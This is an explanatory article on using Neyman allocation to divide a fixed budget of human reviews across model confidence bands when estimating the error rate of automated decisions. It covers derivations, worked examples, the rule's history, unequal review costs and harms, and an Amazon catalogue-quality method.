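# Neyman allocation of audit reviews across model confidence bands

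## What is being measured when automated decisions are audited by confidence band?

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is a rule from survey sampling for dividing a fixed number of observations among the groups of a population. Larger groups get more observations, and so do groups whose members differ more from one another. The rule also applies when a computer model decides many cases and an organisation can pay people to check only a few. The population is then the set of automatic decisions, an observation is one human review, and the groups are bands of the score that the model attaches to each decision. The aim is to estimate how often the decisions are wrong, as precisely as the number of reviews allows.

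### Decisions above a cutoff

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a system of this kind for its yearly survey of workplace injuries (SOII). The survey collects written descriptions from employers, which the bureau converts into standard codes for the occupation, the injury, the part of the body and so on. People did all the coding before survey year 2014. Since then, the bureau has automatically assigned a model's proposed code whenever the model's confidence exceeded a preset threshold. In the first year this covered 26% of occupation codes and no other codes. It covered about 85% of all codes by 2019 and about 92% for 2021–22. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives lower shares for 2023, between 72% and 89% depending on the type of code.

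A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to a decision, meant to express how likely the decision is to be right. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) allows the score to come from a second model that checks the one that made the decision. Decisions that score above a cutoff stand, and a person handles the cases below it.

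A person who reviews a case below the cutoff will usually notice if the model was wrong. Nobody looks at cases above the cutoff, and a wrong injury code in a database looks the same as a right one. Gibbs and colleagues therefore model each decision as either wrong or right, with the result observed only if someone audits it. Their method keeps a small "spot-check" probability for cases above the cutoff.

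Complaints reveal only a skewed selection of errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of online services to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The Commission also reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. That 30% is not an error rate for automated moderation, because users presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong, the figure leaves out decisions they didn't appeal, and it isn't limited to automated decisions.

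### Bands and a worked example

A band is the set of cases whose confidence scores lie between two boundaries. Survey statisticians call it a stratum. If band h holds N_h of the N cases, its band weight is W_h = N_h/N. The organisation knows these weights exactly because every case has a score and the scores are easy to count.

Suppose a system with a cutoff of 0.80 has decided 100,000 cases on its own, and the review budget is n = 1,000 reviews. The cases fall into four bands:

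| Band | Confidence score | Cases N_h | Band weight W_h | Error rate p_h | Wrong decisions | Standard deviation S_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 to 1 | 60,000 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 300 | 0.071 |
| B | 0.95 to 0.99 | 25,000 | 0.25 | 2% | 500 | 0.140 |
| C | 0.90 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 8% | 800 | 0.271 |
| D | 0.80 to 0.90 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.400 |
| All | 0.80 to 1 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 2,600 | 0.159 |

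The numbers are invented. In a real audit, the organisation would know the first four columns but not the last three. The final column is the within-band standard deviation, which measures how much outcomes vary inside a band.

Scores are calibrated when they match the share of decisions that are right, so that decisions scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. They are overconfident when they exceed that share. In bands A, B and C, the error rates are compatible with calibrated scores. Decisions in band D are right 80% of the time, which is the bottom of the band's range, so the scores there are somewhat overconfident unless nearly all of them are 0.80.

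If confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, one minus the average score would equal the error rate, and an audit would be unnecessary. But checking calibration itself requires reviews, and language models tend to be poorly calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer 1,000 exam questions with images and to state their probability of being right. All eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, whose scores were among the better ones, overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the largest overstatement was 59.6 points.

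High-confidence decisions can also be wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents with frequent, systematic labelling mistakes. A model trained on those labels learns the same mistakes and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels, so the paper concludes that establishing the error rate requires human review.

### Why reviewing only the doubtful cases misleads

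Spending every review on low-scoring decisions is a sensible way to find and correct mistakes, because errors are most common among them. In the example, reviewing 1,000 decisions in band D would uncover about 200 errors, while reviewing 1,000 in band A would uncover five.

Reviewing only band D can make the overall error rate look too high or too low. The error rate among the reviewed cases is 20%, nearly eight times the true overall rate of 2.6%. Dividing the 1,000 errors found in band D's 5,000 cases by all 100,000 cases gives 1%, less than half the true rate, because it misses the 1,600 errors in the unreviewed bands. Choi and colleagues derive bounds from revealed outcomes alone, without assumptions about the unreviewed cases. Applied to the complete review of band D, their bounds put the overall error rate between 1% and 96%.

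Statisticians and medical researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, gives two names for it. In medicine it is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Researchers misjudge a diagnostic test if they include only the patients whom doctors selected for the definitive examination. In machine learning it is called selective labels, after 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues on outcomes that become known only when an earlier human decision allows it.

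Auditing only the low-confidence band does not measure how many accepted decisions are wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one language model answer cardiology questions and another check each claim against European guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that the checking model had refuted in its first pass, and 284 were genuine errors. They had to run a separate review to find out how many of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong.

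### The stratified estimate

The way out is to draw some reviews at random from every band and then to undo the uneven sampling by weighting. Let n_h be the quota of band h, meaning the number of reviews it receives, and let p̂_h be the share of wrong decisions among those n_h cases. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h,

the sum over bands of band weight times the error rate found in that band's sample.

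For the accepted claims, Masimov and colleagues used this estimate with two groups, defined by a second model's verdict instead of a confidence score. The second model re-judged 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. Without seeing the models' verdicts, a physician reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, finding 3 errors among the 11 and 2 among the 89. The raw error rate is therefore 5 in 100, or 5%. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 claims gives (289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11), or 3.2%. Masimov and colleagues warn that the raw figure would overstate the miss rate "roughly threefold", but their own numbers give a factor of about 1.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, as expected when two errors account for most of the estimate.

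An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. The stratified estimate is unbiased for any quotas.

1. Band h contains N_h p_h wrong decisions. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the overall error rate, p = Σ W_h p_h.
2. A random draw of n_h cases from the band gives each case the same chance, n_h/N_h, of entering the sample. The expected number of wrong decisions in the sample is therefore N_h p_h × n_h/N_h = n_h p_h.
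3. Dividing by n_h shows that the expected value of p̂_h is p_h. The quota has cancelled out.
4. The weights are known constants, so the expected value of Σ W_h p̂_h is Σ W_h p_h, which is p.

Confidence scores are used only to sort the cases, so the argument holds even when the scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores make the estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues checked by simulation whether the estimate is correct on average, using GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam where the true accuracy was 80.54%. Over 5,000 audits for each budget and each way of setting quotas, the average estimate stayed very close to the truth.

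The proof depends on three conditions. Each band needs at least one review, because otherwise step 3 divides by zero and somebody has to guess that band's error rate. If reviewers pick the easy cases, or the first in the queue, step 2 fails. The quotas must also be set before anyone sees the outcomes, a condition that *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) states for its version of the same estimate.

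If each band in the example gets 250 reviews, reviewers find on average 1.25 errors in band A, 5 in B, 20 in C and 50 in D. The raw error rate is 7.6%, but weighting each band by its share of decisions gives 0.003 + 0.005 + 0.008 + 0.010 = 2.6%. Some studies get the same result by weighting individual cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, groups the model's hits by the model's own probability, samples the ambiguous group heavily, and multiplies each reviewed case by the reciprocal of its chance of selection. Within a band that reciprocal is N_h/n_h, so adding up the weighted errors and dividing by the total number of decisions gives Σ W_h p̂_h.

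The worked example also assumes that reviewers are always right, as Gibbs and colleagues do in their model. Real reviewers make mistakes, and adding more reviews does not remove the resulting bias, for which Choi and colleagues give a formula. If reviewers caught every wrong decision but also marked 1% of the right ones as wrong, the expected estimate in the example would rise from 2.6% to about 3.6%. Hiding the model's score is a partial safeguard, since a reviewer who sees 0.99 beside a decision may be more likely to agree with it. The coders in *Counting the Uncounted* read only the narratives, in shuffled order, without seeing the model's probabilities.

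### How far a single audit can miss

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a given audit. With one review in each band, the stratified estimate would be exactly 0% in about 72% of audits and at least 5% in the rest, yet it would still average 2.6%. A good set of quotas gives the estimate a low variance, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated samples.

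Start inside one band. Record a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, so that the average is the error rate p_h. A share p_h of the cases lies at distance 1 − p_h from that average, and a share 1 − p_h lies at distance p_h. The average squared distance is

p_h(1 − p_h)² + (1 − p_h)p_h² = p_h(1 − p_h),

and its square root is the standard deviation, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). (The exact finite-population version carries an extra factor of N_h/(N_h − 1), which is negligible for bands of thousands.) The spread is zero when all decisions in a band are right, or all wrong, and largest at an error rate of 50%.

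Averaging n_h random reviews divides the variance by n_h. Multiplying by the weight W_h multiplies it by W_h². Because the draws in different bands are independent, the variances add:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² (S_h²/n_h)(1 − n_h/N_h).

The last factor corrects for sampling without replacement. No case is reviewed twice, so each review shrinks the unreviewed part of the band, and a fully reviewed band adds nothing to the variance. With 250 reviews, the factor is 0.95 in band D and 0.996 in band A. When quotas are small relative to the bands, the factor is close to 1 and can be dropped, which leaves Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h.

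Because the weight is squared, band A adds more than four times as much variance as band D at equal quotas, even though band D's error rate is forty times band A's. W_h² S_h² is 0.0018 for band A and 0.0004 for band D.

The baseline for comparing ways to divide the budget is an audit that ignores the bands and draws 1,000 cases at random from all 100,000. This is the formula with a single band of weight 1 and an error rate of 2.6%. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is √(0.026 × 0.974/1,000) = 0.0050, or about 0.50 percentage points. Correcting for sampling without replacement changes only the third digit. Reviewers find 26 errors on average, give or take about five, and the estimate lands between 1.6% and 3.6% about 95% of the time. On average, they find three errors in about 600 reviews from band A and ten in about 50 reviews from band D.

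## How should a fixed number of reviews be divided among the bands?

Suppose an organisation starts with proportional allocation, which sets quotas in proportion to band size. In the worked example, that gives 600 reviews to band A, 250 to B, 100 to C and 50 to D. Band h adds W_h²S_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimate, so one more review there lowers the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². That is 0.0004/50², or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, in band D and 0.0018/600², or 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, in band A. An extra review in band D therefore lowers the variance 32 times as much as one in band A, and the organisation can improve its estimate without doing more reviews by moving some from A to D. Each move narrows the difference, and the moves stop helping once an extra review would lower the variance equally in every band.

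### Deriving the rule

We want quotas that add up to n and make Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h as small as possible, assuming that every review costs the same. The correction for sampling without replacement subtracts Σ W_h S_h²/N, which is the same for all quotas and so doesn't affect the choice. Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a function under a constraint, give the answer in four steps.

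1. Add the constraint to the variance, multiplied by an unknown number λ: L = Σ W_h²S_h²/n_h + λ(Σ n_h − n).
2. Set the derivative with respect to each quota to zero: −W_h²S_h²/n_h² + λ = 0. The variance saved by one more review, W_h²S_h²/n_h², must therefore equal the same number λ in every band.
3. Solve for the quota: n_h = W_h S_h/√λ.
4. The quotas add up to n, so √λ = Σ W_k S_k/n. Substituting this into step 3 gives

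n_h = n W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k.

The solution is Neyman allocation, and it is a minimum because each term W_h²S_h²/n_h is convex in its quota n_h. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, uses the same derivation and prefers it to shorter proofs because it also works for other measures of precision and other cost structures.

Write S̄ = Σ W_h S_h for the average within-band standard deviation, weighted by band size. With Neyman quotas, band h contributes W_h S_h × S̄/n to the variance. Adding up the bands gives the smallest variance that n reviews can achieve:

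Var_min = (Σ W_h S_h)²/n = S̄²/n.

The rule also sets the sampling rate, the share of a band's cases that people review. Dividing the quota by N_h gives (n/N) × (S_h/S̄). The band's size cancels, so a band whose outcomes have twice the standard deviation of another's has twice the sampling rate.

For the example, S̄ is 0.1244 and the quotas are as follows.

| Band | W_h S_h | Neyman quota | Sampling rate | Errors found on average |
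|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0423 | 340 | 0.57% | 1.7 |
| B | 0.0350 | 281 | 1.12% | 5.6 |
| C | 0.0271 | 218 | 2.18% | 17.4 |
| D | 0.0200 | 161 | 3.22% | 32.2 |
| All | 0.1244 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 57 |

Band A gets the most reviews and has the lowest sampling rate. Its reviewers will find only one or two errors in 340 cases. The band still needs that many reviews because it contains 60% of all decisions, so a small mistake in its estimated error rate changes the overall estimate substantially. Band A holds 12% of the wrong decisions and accounts for 34% of the remaining variance.

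The next table compares these quotas with the alternatives. The last column gives the number of reviews each plan would need to match 1,000 reviews under Neyman allocation.

| Plan | Quotas A, B, C, D | Standard error (percentage points) | Reviews needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, bands ignored | about 600, 250, 100, 50 | 0.50 | 1,635 |
| Proportional | 600, 250, 100, 50 | 0.48 | 1,501 |
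| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.41 | 1,072 |
| Neyman | 340, 281, 218, 161 | 0.39 | 1,000 |

These figures are for an organisation that knows the true standard deviations, which no organisation does before it has reviewed anything. Using guessed standard deviations gives somewhat different quotas and a somewhat larger error.

### Neyman's paper and Tschuprow's

The rule takes up a couple of pages in Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Neyman spent most of the paper arguing that random sampling is better than purposive selection, in which investigators pick districts by hand so that their averages match those of the whole country. Arthur Bowley had worked out the theory of sampling from strata, but only for quotas proportional to the size of each stratum. Neyman wrote, "I do not think that this restriction is necessary", and looked for the best quotas.

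Neyman was advising a Warsaw institute on a survey of Polish workers, which drew 1,621 of 123,383 census districts, spread over 113 strata. He thought it would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts in strata where 60% of people were workers as in strata where 5% were. He also warned against dropping the 5% strata, since they might contain as many workers in total, living in quite different conditions. An auditor who wants to skip the high-confidence band because errors are rare there is making the same mistake.

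The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow (also spelled Chuprov or Tchouproff) published the rule in the journal *Metron* in 1923, before Neyman's 1934 paper. In *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, Fienberg and Tanur (1995) noted that Neyman presented the rule without mentioning Tschuprow. Their charitable reading is that he overlooked Tschuprow's result. The omission is odd because Greenwood and Isserlis had publicly accused Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's work on other sampling formulas. Isserlis took part in the discussion of the 1934 paper but missed the omission.

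According to Lusinchi (2020), in *Chuprov and Neyman*, a statistician finally noticed Tschuprow's earlier work in 1950 and contacted Neyman, who published a note titled "Recognition of priority" in 1952. Lusinchi believes that Neyman rediscovered the formulas without knowing of the earlier ones. Kadane's summary of the history adds a 1924 derivation by Kowalsky and credits Fienberg and Tanur with tracing the idea back to Gram in 1883. Fienberg and Tanur attribute the success of Neyman's version to its usefulness, since it gave survey statisticians a procedure to follow, while Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far removed from any actual survey. Some authors credit both men, including Pukelsheim, who uses the name Neyman–Tschuprow allocation in *Efficient rounding of sampling allocations*.

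### Where the gain comes from

Neyman proved the rule without calculus. He rearranged the variance into three terms, which in the notation used here, and without the correction for sampling without replacement, are

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h S_h²/n + Σ n_h (W_h S_h/n_h − S̄/n)² − Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)²/n.

Only the middle term depends on how the organisation divides the reviews. It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero when W_h S_h/n_h is the same in every band, which is Neyman allocation. Under proportional allocation the middle term equals the last one and they cancel, leaving Σ W_h S_h²/n. Neyman allocation therefore reduces the variance by the last term, Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)²/n, compared with proportional allocation. This term measures how much the standard deviations differ between bands.

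Proportional allocation has a gain of its own over a random draw that ignores the bands. The variance of the random draw, p(1 − p)/n, splits into a part within the bands and a part between them:

p(1 − p)/n = Σ W_h S_h²/n + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²/n.

A random draw of 1,000 cases may include 40 cases from band D or 60, and the estimate shifts with that number. Fixing the quota at 50 prevents this and removes the between-band part of the variance.

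In the example, the random draw has a variance of 0.0253/n. Proportional allocation, which draws the same percentage from every band, removes 0.0021 of the 0.0253, about 8%. Neyman allocation removes another 0.0078, or 31%. Nearly four fifths of the total gain therefore comes from sampling the bands at different rates.

Neyman allocation gains little over proportional allocation when errors are common in every band. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is 0.40 at an error rate of 20%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.40 again at 80%, so if every band's error rate lies between 20% and 80%, every standard deviation lies between 0.40 and 0.50. The ratio of the proportional variance to the Neyman variance is then at most (0.4 + 0.5)²/(4 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.0125, however the cases fall among the bands. Proportional allocation therefore needs at most 1.25% more reviews to reach the same variance.

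S_h rises steeply with p_h near zero. When errors are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1 and S_h is close to √p_h, so a band with four times the error rate should have about twice the sampling rate. For two bands of equal size with error rates of 20% and 50%, proportional allocation has 1.2% more variance than Neyman allocation. With error rates of 0.5% and 5%, it has 26% more, even though these rates are far fewer percentage points apart. If 90% of the cases were in a band with no errors, proportional allocation would put 90% of the reviews there and would need ten times as many reviews as Neyman allocation for the same variance, though nobody could be sure the band had no errors without checking it.

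Decisions that a system accepts automatically tend to be at this end of the curve, because the cutoff has already removed the doubtful cases. A model taking a hard exam makes errors far more often. On an exam where GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the answers wrong, Choi and colleagues found hardly any difference between proportional allocation and oracle Neyman allocation, which uses the true standard deviations.

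How well equal quotas work depends on the sizes and error rates of the bands. They match Neyman allocation when W_h S_h is the same in every band. In the example, W_h S_h ranges only from 0.020 to 0.042 because the bands with higher error rates are smaller, so 250 reviews per band is a decent plan. If instead 94% of the cases were in band A and 3%, 2% and 1% in B, C and D, with the same error rates, equal quotas would have more than twice the variance of proportional ones, because three quarters of the reviews would go to 6% of the cases. This is a realistic risk when scores cluster near the top of the scale.

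### How exact the quotas need to be

The middle term of Neyman's expression also gives the price of using the wrong quotas. If n_h* is the Neyman quota and n_h is the quota in use, the variance exceeds the minimum by the fraction

(1/n) Σ (n_h − n_h*)²/n_h.

Small errors in the quotas raise the variance very little, because the increase depends on the squares of the errors. If each quota is off by a tenth, the variance rises by about 1% and the standard error by about 0.5%. Kadane cites Cochran's textbook for the same observation. Approximate standard deviations are therefore often good enough for setting the quotas.

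Large errors matter more, especially when a large band gets too few reviews. The formula divides by the quota in use, so a shortfall raises the variance more than an equal surplus does. If the organisation trusts the scores above 0.99 and gives band A only 100 reviews, the standard error is 0.504 points even when the other 900 are divided among B, C and D in the best possible way. That is slightly worse than the 0.503 points of a random draw that ignores the bands. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger variance than proportional quotas.

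### Whole numbers

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. In the example, the exact quotas are 340.1, 281.2, 218.0 and 160.7. Rounding them, then adding or removing one review if the total is wrong, usually works but doesn't guarantee the best whole-number allocation.

An exact method hands out the reviews one at a time. Kadane starts with one review in every band, the least that the stratified estimate allows. Raising a band's quota from j − 1 to j lowers the variance by

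W_h²S_h²/(j − 1) − W_h²S_h²/j = W_h²S_h²/(j(j − 1)).

The next review goes to the band where this reduction is largest, and the procedure repeats until no reviews are left. With ten reviews in the example, each band starts with one and the other six go to A, B, C, A, B and D in that order, giving quotas of 3, 3, 2 and 2. With 1,000 reviews, the procedure gives 340, 281, 218 and 161, the same as rounding.

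*The Equivalence of Neyman Optimum Allocation for Sampling and Equal Proportions* (Wright, 2012) showed that dividing a sample among strata is the same mathematical problem as dividing the seats of the US House of Representatives among the states. A state corresponds to a band, its population to N_h S_h, and its seats to reviews. The rule that every state has at least one seat corresponds to the rule that every band has at least one review. The "method of equal proportions", which US law has long prescribed for dividing the seats, is therefore an exact whole-number version of Neyman allocation.

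The exact method is easy to program. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020), a post on the statistics blog notstatschat, recommends it but says that it makes no real difference in practice. It matters most when quotas are in single digits, as they may be with many narrow bands. The best rounding also depends on the criterion. Pukelsheim uses a different measure of efficiency, also motivated by variance, and finds that the best rounding is Thomas Jefferson's method, another historical rule for apportioning seats.

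Kadane had a more practical motive for the step-by-step version. He was planning an audit of a government database and could guess how variable the strata were, but he had no idea how long auditors would take to find the paper record for each sampled item. His time estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of two, and conceivably five. Under fixed quotas, the audit might have run out of money with some strata finished and others barely started.

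The step-by-step method avoids this problem because it sets the order of the reviews. The organisation shuffles the cases within each band, then reviews them in the order the method assigns. Whenever the money runs out, the quotas reached so far are the best ones for the amount spent. The decision to stop must not depend on what the reviewers are finding. If someone looks ahead at the next cases and stops because they look troublesome, the estimate is no longer valid.

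### Minimum quotas and bands that run out

The organisation needs at least two reviews from a band to estimate that band's variance from its own sample. It may want a higher minimum if it also wants to know each band's error rate, because Neyman allocation optimises only the overall estimate. With 161 reviews and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate of band D's error rate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

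Minimum quotas raise the variance only slightly when they are close to the Neyman quotas. If the organisation requires at least 200 reviews per band, band D gets 200 and the remaining 800 go to the other bands in Neyman proportions, which gives 324 for A, 268 for B and 208 for C. The variance rises by 1%. The increase is large when there are many small bands, because their extra reviews must come from the large ones.

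The opposite problem arises when the formula gives a band more reviews than it has cases. In the example, this would happen to band D only at a budget of about 31,100 reviews, but in a smaller system it happens at a much smaller budget. Suppose a system has made 2,000 decisions, with the same band weights, error rates and budget of 1,000 reviews. Band D then has 100 cases and a quota of 161 reviews.

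Kadane describes the usual remedy for a band whose quota exceeds its number of cases, which is to review the whole band and recompute the quotas for the rest. Reviewing all 100 cases in band D leaves 900 reviews for the other bands. Neyman allocation would give band C about 234 of these, but band C has only 200 cases, so all of them are reviewed too.

Reviewing bands C and D completely leaves 700 reviews for A and B, which get 383 and 317. Both bands have more cases than that, so the allocation is final. The fully reviewed bands add nothing to the variance, and the standard error is 0.21 points, compared with 0.34 for proportional allocation. The step-by-step method needs no recomputing because a band that has run out of cases gets no further reviews.

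### Guarantees that assume nothing about the bands

Neyman allocation makes the variance as small as possible. An organisation may want something different: a guarantee, fixed before the audit, that the estimate will rarely miss the truth by more than some margin ε, whatever the error rates turn out to be. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. It limits the chance that an average of bounded quantities strays far from its expected value, using only the fact that each quantity lies in a known range. For the stratified estimate, Choi and colleagues give it as

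Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² / Σ(W_h²/n_h)).

The guarantee does not depend on the standard deviations. It is strongest when Σ W_h²/n_h is smallest. Minimizing this sum is the problem from the start of the derivation with every S_h set to 1, so the solution is proportional allocation, n_h = n W_h. Choi and colleagues point out that Neyman and proportional allocation are best by different criteria.

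When nothing is known about the bands, proportional allocation also gives the estimate the smallest worst-case variance. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most one half, so the variance of the estimate is at most Σ W_h²/(4n_h), which is smallest when reviews are allocated in proportion to band size. This maximum occurs when every band is as variable as possible, and then there is no reason to sample one more intensively than another.

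Neyman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. A survey often measures several things, and each has its own standard deviations. When these rise and fall together from stratum to stratum, as they did for the Polish workers, one set of unequal quotas can work for all of them. When they don't, or when nobody yet knows which questions the sample will have to answer, he thought the best general advice was to use proportional quotas. The same applies to an audit that counts several unrelated kinds of error.

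For rare errors, though, the Hoeffding guarantee is too weak to be much use. With 1,000 reviews in the example, it ensures that at least 95% of audits will land within 4.3 percentage points of the truth under proportional allocation, 5.0 points under Neyman allocation and 5.7 under equal quotas. All three margins are larger than the true error rate of 2.6%. The actual spread is far smaller, with about 95% of audits landing within 0.8 points under Neyman allocation and within 0.9 under proportional allocation. Guaranteeing a one-point margin at the same 95% level would take about 18,400 reviews with proportional quotas, or about 24,800 with quotas in Neyman proportions.

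## What changes when some reviews cost more, or some errors do more harm?

Neyman allocation assumes that every review costs the same and every error does equal harm, but in many audits neither is true. A reviewer may need 4 minutes to confirm a clear decision and 15 for a doubtful one, and a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong postcode. The derivation can account for both differences, and each changes only one of its terms.

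### Reviews of unequal cost

Let c_h be the cost of one review in band h, here in minutes, and C the total number of minutes available. The quotas must now satisfy Σ c_h n_h = C instead of adding up to n. The Lagrange steps are otherwise the same as for equal costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives W_h²S_h²/n_h² = λc_h, so the variance saved by one more review, divided by what that review costs, must be the same in every band. Solving for n_h and making the costs add up to C gives

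n_h = C × (W_h S_h/√c_h) / Σ W_k S_k √c_k.

If a review in band h takes time c_h and the total review time is fixed at C, the variance is smallest when the band's quota n_h is proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h. That smallest variance is (Σ W_h S_h √c_h)²/C. Because of the square root, a band whose reviews take four times as long gets half the quota it would otherwise get relative to the other bands. The time spent in a band, c_h n_h, is proportional to W_h S_h √c_h, so among bands with the same W_h S_h, those with slower reviews get fewer reviews but a larger share of the reviewers' time.

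Suppose that in the worked example a review takes 4 minutes in bands A and B, 9 in C and 16 in D, and that the reviewers have 6,000 minutes.

| Band | Minutes per review | Best quota | Minutes spent | Quota if costs are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 402 | 1,607 | 291 |
| B | 4 | 332 | 1,329 | 240 |
| C | 9 | 172 | 1,545 | 186 |
| D | 16 | 95 | 1,519 | 137 |
| All | | 1,001 | 6,000 | 855 |

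(Rounding explains the small differences in the totals. The whole-number quotas take 6,004 minutes, and dropping one review from band A brings them to exactly 6,000.)

The last column shows the ordinary Neyman allocation, scaled down proportionally to fit into 6,000 minutes. This plan uses 37% of the time on band D and allows only 855 reviews. Its standard error is 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the best quotas, and its variance is about 9% higher.

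Ignoring costs usually raises the variance only modestly. If the most expensive review costs twice as much as the cheapest, the increase is at most 3%, for any band sizes and error rates. The maximum increase is 12.5% for a factor of four, as in the example, and 56% for a factor of sixteen. Rough estimates of review times are therefore good enough.

Differences in review time can also change which of the simpler plans is better. In the example, equal quotas give lower variance than proportional quotas when all reviews take the same time. With the review times above and a budget of 6,000 minutes, equal quotas give 37% more variance than the best plan, while proportional quotas give 19% more because they include few slow reviews.

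Only the ratios between costs affect the proportions. When costs differ, Kadane's step-by-step method assigns the next review to the band where it reduces variance most per unit of cost. For a band's jth review, that reduction per unit of cost is W_h²S_h²/(c_h j(j − 1)). The order of reviews stays the same if every review takes twice as long as planned.

The method assumes that the cost of a review doesn't depend on its result. Kadane noted that a discrepancy may cost more to research than a clean item, but left that case out of his article. Such a difference is probably common in audits of automatic decisions. If a reviewer needs 3 minutes for a right decision and 20 for a wrong one, the average is 3.1 minutes in band A and 6.4 in band D. Those averages can go into the formula. But the reviewers should then complete their quotas even if they overrun. A sample with many errors takes longer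 to review, so stopping when the time runs out would make the sample size depend on the findings.

### Errors of unequal harm

An organisation may care more about how much harm errors do than about how many there are. It then needs to estimate the average loss per decision. Reviewers record 0 for a right decision and the size of the loss for a wrong one. The stratified estimate works as before, with each band's average loss in place of its error rate.

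Only the within-band variance changes. Suppose the loss from an error in band h has mean μ_h and variance σ_h², and let X be the recorded loss.

1. A share p_h of the decisions is wrong, so the average of X is p_h μ_h.
2. The average of X² among wrong decisions is σ_h² + μ_h², so over the whole band it is p_h(σ_h² + μ_h²).
3. The variance is the average of X² minus the square of the average: p_h(σ_h² + μ_h²) − p_h²μ_h². Rearranged, this is

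S_h² = p_h σ_h² + p_h(1 − p_h)μ_h².

If every error does 1 unit of harm, the first part is zero and the second is the usual p_h(1 − p_h). If all errors within a band do the same harm μ_h, the standard deviation is μ_h times √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Either way, the new S_h goes into the same allocation formulas, with or without the adjustment for review costs.

Suppose errors in band A do five times the harm of errors elsewhere, and all reviews again cost the same. Band A's W_h S_h rises from 0.042 to 0.212, while the other three still add up to 0.082. A's share of 1,000 reviews goes from 340 to about 720, and B, C and D get about 119, 92 and 68. Band A still has 12% of the errors, but it now accounts for 39% of the loss. Keeping the quotas designed for the error rate would give the estimated loss 64% more variance than the new allocation does.

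The spread of losses σ_h can matter more than the average loss μ_h. When errors are rare, S_h² is close to p_h(μ_h² + σ_h²). Suppose errors in band A still cause an average loss of 5, but 99 in 100 cause no loss and the hundredth causes a loss of 500. The formula now assigns 963 of the 1,000 reviews to band A. Even so, reviewers would find a harmful error there in only about 5% of audits. In the other 95%, they would estimate band A's loss as zero, so the estimate of the total loss would usually be far too low, even though it is unbiased.

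No set of quotas across these four bands fixes that. If the organisation can identify high-stakes decisions before review, for instance by payment size, it can put them in their own band and review many or all of them.

### Amazon's catalogue

Online shops know in advance roughly how much an error would matter, because they count the visits to each product page. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes how Amazon estimates the share of customer attention that goes to products with defective information. Each product has a weight, such as its number of visits, and the weighted rate is the total weight of the defective products divided by the total weight of all products.

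Amazon's problem was cost, since frequent human audits of a huge catalogue are very expensive. The method saves reviews by reusing one audit over several months. At the start of a cycle, auditors check a random sample of products. They use it to estimate the weighted rate directly and to measure a defect classifier's true positive rate (the share of defective products it flags) and false positive rate (the share of sound products it flags). At later dates nobody audits anything. The classifier runs over the catalogue, and the analysts correct its raw weighted rate:

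corrected rate = (raw rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose 2.5% of attention goes to defective products, and a classifier flags half of the defective products and 5% of the sound ones. The raw rate is 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 97.5% = 6.125%, more than twice the true rate. The correction gives (6.125 − 5)/(50 − 5), which is the true 2.5%.

This works only if the classifier performs as it did at the baseline and equally well on popular and unpopular products. If its performance differs with popularity, Sadinle and colleagues suggest splitting the products into strata by weight, correcting each stratum separately and combining the results by each stratum's share of total attention. This gives a stratified estimate that uses shares of attention in place of band weights.

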